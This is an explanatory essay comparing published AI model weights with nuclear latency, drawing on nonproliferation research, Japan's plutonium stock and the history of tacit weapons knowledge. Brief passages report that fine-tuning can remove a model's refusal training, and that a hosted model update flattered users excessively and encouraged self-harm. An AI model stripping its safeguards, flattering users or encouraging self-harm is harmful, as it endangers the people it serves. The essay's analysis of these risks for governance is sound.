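# Open-weight AI models and nuclear latency: how published weights spread dangerous capability for good

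## Nuclear latency and open-weight models: the ideas needed

Nuclear latency means having the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons without having built them. Researchers usually measure it by whether a state can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and more states have reached that point than have built a bomb. An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, even if its developer keeps the training data and code private. In both cases, someone could do serious harm but has not done it and may never do it, and everyone else has to decide how to respond to the ability alone. A state acquires nuclear latency over years, mostly in buildings that inspectors can visit, whereas a developer that publishes a capable model makes the same file available to every government, company, criminal group and hobbyist at once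 and cannot take it back.

### What a nuclear weapon programme needs

A programme to build a bomb needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), a working design, and an organisation able to build and test the device. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, and gas centrifuges raise that share by spinning a uranium compound at high speed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235 and weapons material about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tracks nuclear material worldwide and inspects the plants that handle it, estimates that just 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium would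 be enough for a first bomb.

*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) divides the work into more parts. Besides the material and the warhead, it lists a delivery vehicle, armed forces able to deploy, guard and maintain the weapon, and a political strategy for keeping the option open in the meantime. A state can skip most of these additional parts only if it wants a single test explosion rather than an arsenal.

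Fissile material has been the bottleneck for two reasons. First, it is hard to make. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* calls production the most difficult step in making nuclear weapons. Second, it is comparatively easy to observe and count, as Levite and Dalton point out, whereas a small team can work on warhead calculations in an ordinary office. Nuclear inspections (officially "safeguards", a word with another meaning in AI) depend on being able to observe and count the material. The IAEA's mandate covers fissile material and the activities around it, and no international body has a mandate to check on warhead design or missiles. Much of supply-side control, which tries to prevent proliferation by denying states materials, equipment or designs, also targets fissile material.

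### Latency, hedging and breakout time

Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count a state as latent once it has an operating enrichment or reprocessing capability. According to Lodgaard's summary, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann distinguishes partial latency, when a state can make grams of fissile material in a laboratory, from full latency, when it can make enough for at least one bomb.

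Hedging is deliberately keeping the option of a weapon open without deciding to build one. Levite and Dalton reserve "latency" for capacity that accumulates unintentionally as a by-product of a peaceful programme, and they place it more than two years from a weapon. On their rough scale, a hedging state is more than six months away, and a "threshold" state could have a device within about three to six months of a decision. The distinction between hedging and latency is useful for judging governments but hard to apply to AI, where an outsider can see at most that someone has downloaded a file. The wider sense of latency, which means capacity regardless of intention, therefore suits the comparison better.

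Breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb after deciding to do so. CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* notes that the weapon itself requires other technologies, and getting a bomb can take much longer than the breakout time. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, US intelligence estimated before the 2025 strikes on Iran that the country needed one to two weeks to produce the uranium and at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon.

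These intervals matter because they give others time to act. In March 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that an armed attack would push his country into building a nuclear bomb. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, collects many such attempts to gain influence from an unbuilt weapon, and argues that they are weaker when the weapon would take longer to build. The further a state is from a bomb, the more chances its adversary has to stop the programme with sanctions, inducements or air strikes.

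### What publishing the weights hands over

A model's weights are the numbers, hundreds of billions of them or more in the largest models, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer passes enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time, using thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Running the finished model does not change the weights and costs a tiny fraction as much per use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that the weights embody this very resource-intensive training process. Anyone who downloads them gets the product of that process without paying for it. The nearest nuclear counterpart would be a gift of enriched uranium rather than centrifuge drawings, although a file, unlike uranium, is not used up.

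Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. A hospital can use it to adapt a model to clinical notes, and someone else can use it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Distillation trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it part of the stronger model's ability. Because distillation needs only outputs, it also works against hosted models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers. In that case, the developer can watch for signs of distillation and cut off the account.

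According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve its defences as people find holes in them, decide who may use the model, and withdraw it. These powers depend on controlling the servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can still publish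 a corrected version of an open model, but the correction reaches only those who choose to adopt it (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

Model safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Filters and monitors are separate programs, so anyone running a private copy of the model can leave them out, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as trivial. Refusal training is part of the weights and takes more effort to remove, though not much more at present. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They think a defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious.

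Publishing weights has real benefits. Anyone can run a published model on private machines without sending data to a provider, adapt it to a neglected language or a specialised job, and rely on it not to change suddenly. Outside researchers can audit it and study how it works internally. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread the capacity to build and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories.

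### The time to a usable capability

A latent dangerous capability, in the sense borrowed here from nuclear latency, is harm that an actor could do within a stated time with what it can obtain, but has not done. Machine-learning researchers also speak of latent capabilities when they mean abilities hidden inside a model, which is a different subject. A simple rule gives the stated time. Where steps must follow one another, add their durations; where they can run side by side, take the longest. For a bomb that comes to roughly:

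time to a weapon = the longer of (making the material, preparing the rest of the device) + final assembly

The Congressional Research Service's history of estimates on Iran illustrates the rule. When negotiators concluded the 2015 nuclear deal, US intelligence estimated that Iran would need about a year to make the fissile material for a weapon and about a year for the other steps. It assumed that Iran could do both in parallel, so the total was also about a year. By the spring of 2022, US officials thought that Iran could make the material in as little as one week, but that the other steps would still take about a year. Breakout time, the time needed to make the material, had fallen about fiftyfold, but the total time to a weapon was still about a year if Iran did both in parallel. Most of the remaining work was now the part that inspectors are least able to observe.

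Someone who wants to cause harm with AI needs a sufficiently capable model and its complements, meaning whatever else the harm requires, such as hardware, skill, materials and access to a target. Publishing the model's weights cuts the time needed to obtain the model to almost nothing for everyone, but leaves the other steps. How much time that saves overall depends on those steps. In an invented example, a group needs 12 months to get unrestricted use of a model, 3 months to set up hardware, 6 months to recruit skilled people and 1 month to act. If the first three steps run in parallel, the total is 13 months, and publication reduces it to 7. If recruitment takes 18 months instead of 6, the total is 19 months with or without publication. If recruitment takes 18 months and also has to wait for the model, because recruits can only learn the work by practising with it, publication reduces the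 total from 31 months to 19.

| Invented case | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Skill takes 6 months, alongside the other steps | 13 months | 7 months |
| Skill takes 18 months, alongside the other steps | 19 months | 19 months |
| Skill takes 18 months and requires the model first | 31 months | 19 months |

The actors who gain most are therefore those who already had everything else they needed. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Smaller models need less hardware, so more actors can gain from them.

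The rule needs two refinements. First, the wait to obtain a model is finite even without a release. Many people can already open an account with a hosted model and try to get past its safeguards, and a comparable open-weight model tends to follow a closed one after a lag, which AISI in July 2026 put at four to seven months for hacking skills. Any estimate of a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what is already available by other means, has to allow for both. Second, a capable model can also shorten the skill step by explaining the work or doing part of it. How much it helps depends on how good the model is, and a hosted model will give the same help to anyone who defeats its safeguards.

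The rule does not establish how long each step takes. Levite and Dalton warn that practically any estimate of how far a state is from a bomb reflects the estimator's perspective. Nuclear assessors can at least count centrifuges and kilograms of nuclear material, but nobody has a comparable inventory for most of the complements to a published model.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

When most writers on open weights call release irreversible, they mean that copies cannot be recalled. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can close it again. By contrast, a state can ship its fissile material abroad or dilute it, and inspectors can confirm that it has done so.

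The claim that knowledge cannot be unlearned is about people. US officials judged that even if Iran had returned to the limits of the 2015 deal, its breakout time would have stayed below the original one year, because its engineers had gained experience with more sophisticated centrifuges. An agreement could remove the machines, but the engineers would keep that experience. The claim is not absolute, though, because people retire and forget. Their tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and contact with others and that written instructions do not carry, can disappear with them.

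Harm cannot be undone. A death is permanent however common the weapon was, and even if someone could later have taken the weapon away.

These senses do not always apply together. A criminal may do lasting damage with a hosted model that its developer withdraws the next day. A published model may stay in circulation for decades while the danger from it falls, because software makers have repaired the flaws it could exploit. AISI writes that the release of a dangerous model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The model's availability certainly persists, but the size of the risk can change, as AISI itself assumes when it advises defenders to prepare before today's best hacking skills become freely available. Even if a recall were possible, users would keep what they had learned from the model and any other models they had distilled from it.

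### The nuclear analogy and its critics

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw explicitly on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Hatz groups them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The works range from a study of how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the wartime bomb project to proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Hatz has no separate category for latency. She discusses published weights mainly through a 2024 work by Sastry and colleagues, who want governments to control advanced chips by the same logic they apply to fissile material. According to Hatz, they concede that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

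The critics she reports make four main objections: unlike nuclear weapons, AI is a general-purpose technology, is digital, is hard to detect, and is developed by private companies rather than governments. Klyman and Piliero (2024) make all four in *AI and the A-bomb*. They count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. They also argue that the movement of reactors, centrifuges and scientists across borders is relatively easy to notice, whereas very little can prevent the spread of an openly released model. They do accept one parallel, between enrichment and advanced chips, because a bomb and a large model each require a scarce physical input.

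Klyman and Piliero's argument from AI's general purpose relies on a sharp line between civil and military nuclear work, and they overstate the contrast. An ordinary power programme may have no use for bomb-grade enrichment, but CFR Education notes that the same materials, technology and expertise can serve both reactor fuel and weapons, which makes proliferation exceptionally difficult to monitor. If the line were that sharp, there would be hardly any latent states to study. Their objection is therefore strong against comparing AI with a warhead but weaker against comparing it with an enrichment plant, though a model has vastly more legitimate uses than a plant does. The objection that AI is digital applies as strongly to latency as to weapons, because nuclear inspections depend on material that inspectors can weigh, which a downloaded file lacks.

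Hatz replies that the comparison can be valuable without close similarity. Nuclear history supplies concepts, warnings and a wider sense of what governments might attempt, and learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Her sample somewhat favours that conclusion, since she included only works that already engage with a nuclear case in order to learn from it. Her reply still holds, but only if the comparison is specific enough to fail at an identifiable point. For example, if we know that a nuclear control works because someone can count the material, we can ask whether anything about a published model can be counted instead. The general observation that AI is not like the bomb doesn't help anyone choose a policy.

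## Japan and other states that could build a bomb but have not

Japan is the usual example of a latent nuclear state. It has power reactors, an enrichment plant, tonnes of separated plutonium and no nuclear weapons. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* reports that in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could have a crude device within a year. Other analysts say two years, or less than six months. Political scientists disagree about whether a state gains anything from being able to build a bomb if it has not built one. How they think the gain comes about determines how much of the theory could also apply to a government, or anyone else, with a capable open-weight model on its servers.

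### Japan's plutonium and its alliance

Japan has plutonium because it plans to run a closed fuel cycle, in which reactors reuse the uranium and plutonium from spent fuel. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy* gives efficient use of resources and less radioactive waste as the official reasons for the cycle. Much of the cycle is not operating. Construction of the main reprocessing plant, at Rokkasho, began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997, according to World Energy, an industry news site. *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan*, from the country's Nuclear Regulation Authority, still lists the plant as under construction in 2025. Operators are dismantling the older plant at Tokai and the Monju fast reactor, and only four working power reactors use fuel containing recovered plutonium.

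*The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, puts the country's plutonium stock at about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan. The rest was in the United Kingdom (21.7 tonnes) and France (12.8 tonnes), where plants had reprocessed Japanese fuel. The stock in Japan grew from 8.6 tonnes during the year, although Japan separated no plutonium, because about 1.3 tonnes came back from France as reactor fuel. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for a first bomb, the plutonium in Japan would be enough for more than 1,200 bombs. Much of it is in finished fuel or mixed with uranium in powder, so bomb-makers would have to extract it first. Even so, of the nine countries that drew up common guidelines for reporting such stocks, Japan is the only one without nuclear weapons that holds more than a trace.

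Japanese law limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Japan accepts inspections of all its nuclear material, and under a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, it gives inspectors wider access. In June 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no sign of diverted or undeclared material in Japan during 2025. The accounts are detailed enough to show that measurements at the reprocessing plants that year found 3.2 kilograms less material than the records listed, a difference that measurement error or powder stuck to equipment can explain.

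Japan also has a 1960 treaty that commits the United States to defend it, and Washington has long said that this protection includes American nuclear weapons. Tokyo therefore has less reason to build its own, and would put the alliance at risk by trying. Japan's ability to build a bomb may also influence Washington, which has reason to reassure an ally that has an alternative to American protection. In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) reports that US allies that have enrichment or reprocessing plants but are not rushing towards a bomb eventually host more American troops.

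It is unclear whether Japan's latency is deliberate. Fuhrmann quotes one former defence minister who credited it with "very great defensive deterrent functions" and another who called it a tacit nuclear deterrent. An unnamed defence official told an interviewer that Japan would begin building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil. But Japan would have ordinary reasons to want reprocessing even if it had no interest in a bomb. Cooling pools at its power plants were nearly 80% full of spent fuel in December 2025, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*. The energy and defence ministries may value the same reprocessing plants for different reasons.

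South Korea has neither Japan's enrichment and reprocessing plants nor its plutonium. In the 1970s it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and the American ambassador warned that this put its entire security and political relationship with Washington at risk. South Koreans are now debating whether to build a bomb and whether to acquire the same enrichment and reprocessing capability as Japan. The interest in a bomb arises because North Korea now has one and some South Koreans doubt that the United States would risk its own cities for Seoul. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, Washington said it would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

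### How many latent states went on to arm

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted such states using a dataset of 253 enrichment and reprocessing facilities from 1939 to 2012. They found that 31 countries developed the capacity to build a bomb and that 10 of these acquired an arsenal, while the other 21, about two-thirds, did not. The ten are the nine states that have nuclear weapons today and South Africa, which later dismantled its own. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine are not among the ten because they inherited Soviet warheads and returned them to Moscow. Fuhrmann's later version of the data has about 250 sites in 33 countries.

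The later database counts even laboratory-scale work, so it includes states that were far from having a weapon. A stricter definition would shorten the list of latent states and raise the share that built weapons, but it would not change the finding that many governments acquired the most sensitive technology without building a bomb.

### Hedging, and the advantage of being halfway

Some states have deliberately kept the ability to build a bomb without building one. Ariel Levite gave the standard account of this strategy, called hedging, in a 2002 article. He defined it as maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons within a few weeks to a few years, using the state's own technology. Appearing to have the option can bring a government some of the benefit of having it. Levite also noted that states hedge when they give up weapons programmes.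 A government may keep its enrichment plant in case abandoning the programme turns out to have been a mistake.

Vipin Narang, another political scientist, sorts hedgers by what keeps them from going further. A technical hedger has the basic capability, usually from civil work, but its leaders have not seriously planned a weapon. An insurance hedger intends to build one if its security gets much worse, above all if its ally abandons it. Narang puts Japan in this group. A hard hedger has assembled most of what a weapons programme needs but holds back for domestic political reasons. The distinction is useful because each type would react to different events. An insurance hedger would respond to doubts about its ally's protection, while a change of government might be enough to change a hard hedger's course.

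Tristan Volpe argues that a state that bargains with its nuclear programme has the most leverage when its capability is moderate. Such a state threatens to build a bomb if its demands are refused and promises not to if they are met. With very little capability, the threat is not credible. Once the state can make fissile material and turn it into a weapon, rivals assume that it will build a bomb whatever they concede, so they do not believe the promise. Fuhrmann accepts that reassurance gets harder as a programme advances but doubts that it becomes impossible. A state with an enrichment plant can still join the NPT, avoid work on explosives and refrain from digging a test site, and he thinks that rivals notice this restraint.

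### How an unbuilt bomb could deter

The promise Volpe describes is part of deterrence in general. As the economist Thomas Schelling put it, a threat to shoot someone who takes one more step works only if that person will be safe standing still. Fuhrmann asks how a state without a weapon could make both the threat and the promise believable. He describes three ways to deter an attack or other hostile act, and predicts that each suits a different kind of programme.

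| Mechanism | What the state threatens | If its programme is restrained | If it is racing for a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | To build a weapon | Possible | Unlikely |
| Deterrence by delayed attack | To build a weapon and then use it | Possible | Possible |
| Deterrence by doubt | To use a weapon it might already have | Unlikely | Possible |

The obvious weakness of all of these is delay. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and Fuhrmann doubts that any non-nuclear state today could assemble a bomb that fast. The threat is also expensive to carry out, so nobody believes it over small matters. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, Japan sent up fighters, but no one expected it to build a bomb in response. A weapons programme may also provoke an attack. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps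 counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered striking an adversary's nuclear plants.

His conditions for success address these weaknesses. The state needs a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, which shortens the delay, and the dispute must be serious enough to justify the cost. Restraint makes a preventive attack less tempting. Deterrence by proliferation also requires restraint, because a rival that expects the state to build the bomb anyway gains nothing by behaving well.

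A rival also has to know about the plant. Fuhrmann compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. The two would have needed about the same time to build a bomb, and Belgium might have been faster. But only Argentina's neighbours and rivals worried, because Argentina was producing fissile material, while Belgium had stopped, though it still had the engineers and industry. A running plant attracts attention. Because it is expensive and reduces diplomatic goodwill, it also suggests that the government is serious about keeping the option of a bomb.

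### Does it work?

Fuhrmann tests the theory on pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010. He measures how the similarity of their foreign policies, judged by their votes at the United Nations, changes after one of them acquires an enrichment or reprocessing capability. He first uses matching and weighting to find comparable pairs in which neither state's status changed. He then uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in voting similarity within these comparison pairs from the change over the same years within pairs in which one state gained the capability. This removes fixed differences between the pairs and any trend that affected them all equally.

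The rivals' positions became 8 to 12% more similar over the first six years when the newly latent state had a restrained programme, but 10 to 32% less similar when it was racing for a bomb. Elsewhere, Fuhrmann reports that restrained latent states had fewer international crises and their rivals were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, while states racing for a bomb faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

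Mehta and Whitlark, whose definition of latency the first section used, were much more pessimistic in 2017. They compared measures of latency with various military and bargaining outcomes and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected Iran, for example, to lose more than it gained from its enrichment programme.

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. For example, if latency improved relations by 10% for restrained states and worsened them by 20% for racing ones, a sample with two restrained states for every racing one would show an average effect of zero, although latency mattered in every case. Fuhrmann criticizes earlier studies, including his own with Tkach, for not identifying the conditions under which latency deters. But averaging cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that latent states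 were less often the targets of military disputes, which points in the opposite direction from Mehta and Whitlark's result. The choice of outcomes and comparisons must also matter.

The outcomes may be compatible, since a latent state can attract sanctions and demands and still make a rival more careful about starting a war. The voting measure shows that two rivals moved closer together but not which of them moved. If the latent state gave way under pressure, its votes would also come to resemble its rival's, and what Mehta and Whitlark call coercion would appear in the statistics as a benefit. A government may also start a restrained programme while its relations with a rival are already improving, and matching can correct for that only if the data show the improvement before the programme began.

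Fuhrmann's conditional answer still seems more plausible, since it would be odd if rivals reacted the same way to Japan and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. The size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. Estimates of it depend on which governments researchers judge to have been restrained, and rivals at the time had to make that judgement with less information.

### Europe's proposed "AI latency"

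Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, apply the idea to AI. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete with the best American and Chinese models, but that if it merely buys access to foreign models, it will have nothing to fall back on when that access ends. One estimate is that a fully independent European digital industry would cost $300 billion and take a decade to build. They recommend that Europe instead follow Japan's example and develop "AI latency", the ability to put a good-enough replacement into service quickly in a crisis, mostly by adapting open-weight models.

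Under the plan, a permanent public laboratory would distil and fine-tune leading open-weight models, as Singapore's SEA-LION programme has done with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Governments would pay for shared computing and datasets, and for training people in every stage of building a model. Public offices would buy some open-source systems and practise switching between suppliers. Finally, the participating countries would agree in advance what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of a hosted model that critical services use. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, the alliance's collective-defence clause, because they fear governments would otherwise still be arguing when action was needed.

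A month after they published, the danger they had in mind became real. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a hosted model. The magazine Lawfare describes this as the first time the US had applied such controls to a model rather than to chips. Within two days, the Chinese company Z.ai had released the open-weight GLM-5.2 and Rio de Janeiro's city government had published a model built on Qwen. The department later reversed its decision. Lawfare treats both releases as responses to the controls. Training a large model takes longer than two days, so the controls affected at most the timing and advertising of the releases, but they plainly gave other governments a reason to want their own copy of a model.

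The term "latency" fits part of this proposal, which involves a partial capability, a shorter path to the full one, and a political decision to take the last step. It is less clear what Europe would threaten. Ward-Jackson and McBride promise deterrence as well as resilience, but all of Fuhrmann's mechanisms deter by punishment, and Europe wouldn't punish anyone by having its own model. The proposal makes sense as deterrence by denial, which works by making a hostile act less likely to succeed. If Europe can replace an American model in a few weeks, Washington gains less by cutting it off. This kind of latency also doesn't frighten rivals into a preventive attack, so it largely avoids the problem that Fuhrmann and Volpe focus on.

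Japan legally owns its plutonium, and the stock lasts. Of the 9.9 tonnes held inside the country, about 2 kilograms were lost to radioactive decay in 2025. If Europe relied on open-weight models, it would not control the supply of new ones. Nobody can take back a model that has been downloaded, but it falls behind newer models. If Europe's best open-weight model is five months behind the frontier on the day that new releases stop, it will be 17 months behind a year later, unless European engineers improve it. That may not matter to a hospital that needs its records summarised, but it matters a great deal to anyone defending a network against attackers with newer models.

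Many governments already depend on such releases. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and developers have disclosed how 40 of those were made. Seventeen were built from scratch, 19 on an existing open-weight model and 4 both ways, so 23 of the 40 relied at least partly on an existing open-weight model. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Chinese laboratories now make most of the capable open-weight models. If Europe used open-weight models to protect itself against dependence on the United States, it would therefore be relying largely on China.

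Beijing has begun to signal that it could restrict access to Chinese models. In July, the Chinese commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including a possible ban on public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging system in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. The ministry's draft export controls, which followed on 16 October, cover 23 AI technologies, and their targets include top-ranked foundation models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

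The draft stops short of a ban, since it exempts technology that is already public and leaves foreign customers free to use hosted Chinese models, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. It also offers simplified licences for open-source exports, but a ministry can still refuse them. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes a potential shift in China's long embrace of open-weight models, and Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks the most powerful ones are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Companies also decide for each model whether to publish its weights. In July Alibaba said that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, according to the Atlantic Council, but that promise does not cover later models.

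The other two things Europe would need, computing power and skilled people, are more like Japan's assets because they remain when a supplier loses interest. If releases stopped, Europe could keep training from the last model it had downloaded, but only if it had enough chips and experienced engineers. Otherwise that model would slowly go out of date. Relying on chips would still make Europe dependent on the United States, since American companies design most of the best ones and Washington already restricts their export. The laboratory and its staff are probably the parts of the proposal that best justify the word "latency".

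In this arrangement, Beijing most resembles Fuhrmann's latent state. It has a visible capability, controls the last step, and can seek advantage by leaving others unsure whether it will take that step. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the October draft this way, arguing that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of models but is making clear that it can. A latent nuclear state threatens to build a bomb, while Beijing threatens to stop releasing models. Beijing's threat works only for models that nobody has published yet.

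### Where the theory stops

The discussion so far has covered only governments, but most people who download a model do not represent one, and latent deterrence does not apply to them.

The theory applies only if a rival knows about the capability. Belgium could have built a bomb in the early 1980s, but this gave it no influence because nobody was thinking about it. A person who anonymously downloads a model to plan a crime is in the same position by choice, because they want no one to know. Announcing the download would not give them much influence either, because anyone can copy a free file in an afternoon, and a rival could not tell from the download who is serious. An enrichment plant, by contrast, is expensive, so a rival can infer that a government that builds one has more than a passing interest.

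Japan's kind of nuclear latency also requires a government that can stop short of building a bomb and convince others that it has. Japan can open its nuclear plants to inspectors and avoid bomb design work, and foreign officials can watch it do so year after year. No similar record exists for a private copy of a model, whose owner can switch from harmless work to an attack without building anything new. A loose group may also share a model among members who have never met, and no member's promise binds the others.

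States can also use latent deterrence to bargain. Brazil's military government wrote in a secret 1978 document that nuclear latency increased the country's political and economic bargaining power. Most people who download open-weight models don't want that kind of power, and the few who are dangerous mostly want to do harm or be paid for it. Ransomware gangs are the nearest exception, but they bargain with files they have already locked or stolen. A company would probably ignore a gang that only claimed to have a capable model. A known armed group with territory and a political programme might be able to use latency roughly as a state does, but that would be because it had become more like a state, and the weights would have contributed little.

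The restraint of latent states is weak evidence that users of open-weight models will show restraint too. The 21 countries that stopped short of a bomb had allies to lose, treaties to break and rivals who might bomb their plants, and there were only 31 latent states to watch. An anonymous user risks little beyond criminal prosecution, and only if the police can find him. Most users will never want to hurt anyone, which is a better reason for optimism than any treaty, but users could far outnumber latent states. If one in ten thousand would misuse a model, the expected number of misusers is close to zero among 31 actors and a hundred among a million users.

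## The Nth Country Experiment and South Africa: how weapons knowledge is passed on and lost

Few states have built a bomb, and the explanation may be restraint or that most of them don't know how. In the 1960s the US government tested the second explanation by asking three young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. They succeeded, which suggested that secrecy protects very little. But thirty years later, two sociologists who had interviewed weapons designers argued that so much of the necessary knowledge is practical skill that the world could lose it. This disagreement matters for open-weight models because a downloaded file preserves written knowledge indefinitely and may also provide some of the skill.

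### Three physicists and a library

By the spring of 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons and China was about to become the fifth. Pentagon officials wanted to know which country would be the last, or "nth", to get them. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the secret experiment they set up at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. Livermore chose three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons design. They could read anything unclassified and found a great deal, partly because the American "Atoms for Peace" programme had published so much to promote civil nuclear power abroad. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing. An intermediary took the description to weapons designers, whose names the three never learned, and the designers calculated the result and sent it back.

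The physicists worked part-time for three years and submitted their design in 1967. The Pentagon then sent them on a tour to brief government agencies and research institutions. Nobody told them whether the design would work until after the last briefing, when a Livermore designer said the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor for a new nuclear state was fissile material, not scientific knowledge. That is probably right about design, but the experiment did not test the rest of the work. Nobody built the device, so experts judged only a design on paper. The three physicists did not have to produce uranium or plutonium, manufacture precise parts, or keep a large organisation going under a government that might lose interest. The anonymous designers also spared them experiments that a real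 nth country would have had to pay for and interpret alone. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which one of them later called their big advantage over the Manhattan Project scientists.

### The argument that the bomb could be "uninvented"

In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, challenged the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They made the case to newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, and MacKenzie reprinted the full academic article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

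The argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and pass on without meeting. Riding a bicycle depends on tacit knowledge, because most people who can ride one can't explain how. If building a bomb required only explicit knowledge, anyone with fissile material and a full set of documents could do it quickly. But if it also requires tacit knowledge, each new programme will have to repeat much of the earlier work, however good its documents are.

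MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for signs of this repetition, beginning with the first bomb. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the bomb to be easy to build once they had the fissile material. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory was first planned for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because engineering jobs that had looked routine turned out to be hard.

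They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but insisted that these did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking as people retired.

Their last evidence was the record of later programmes. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain tried to copy the same bomb with the help of scientists who had worked on it at Los Alamos, and took five years. Livermore, which opened in 1952, had formal access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests failed.

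MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if every country stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, the people with the tacit knowledge would die and their successors would have to reinvent the weapons. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows rearmament and may make a disarmed world more stable.

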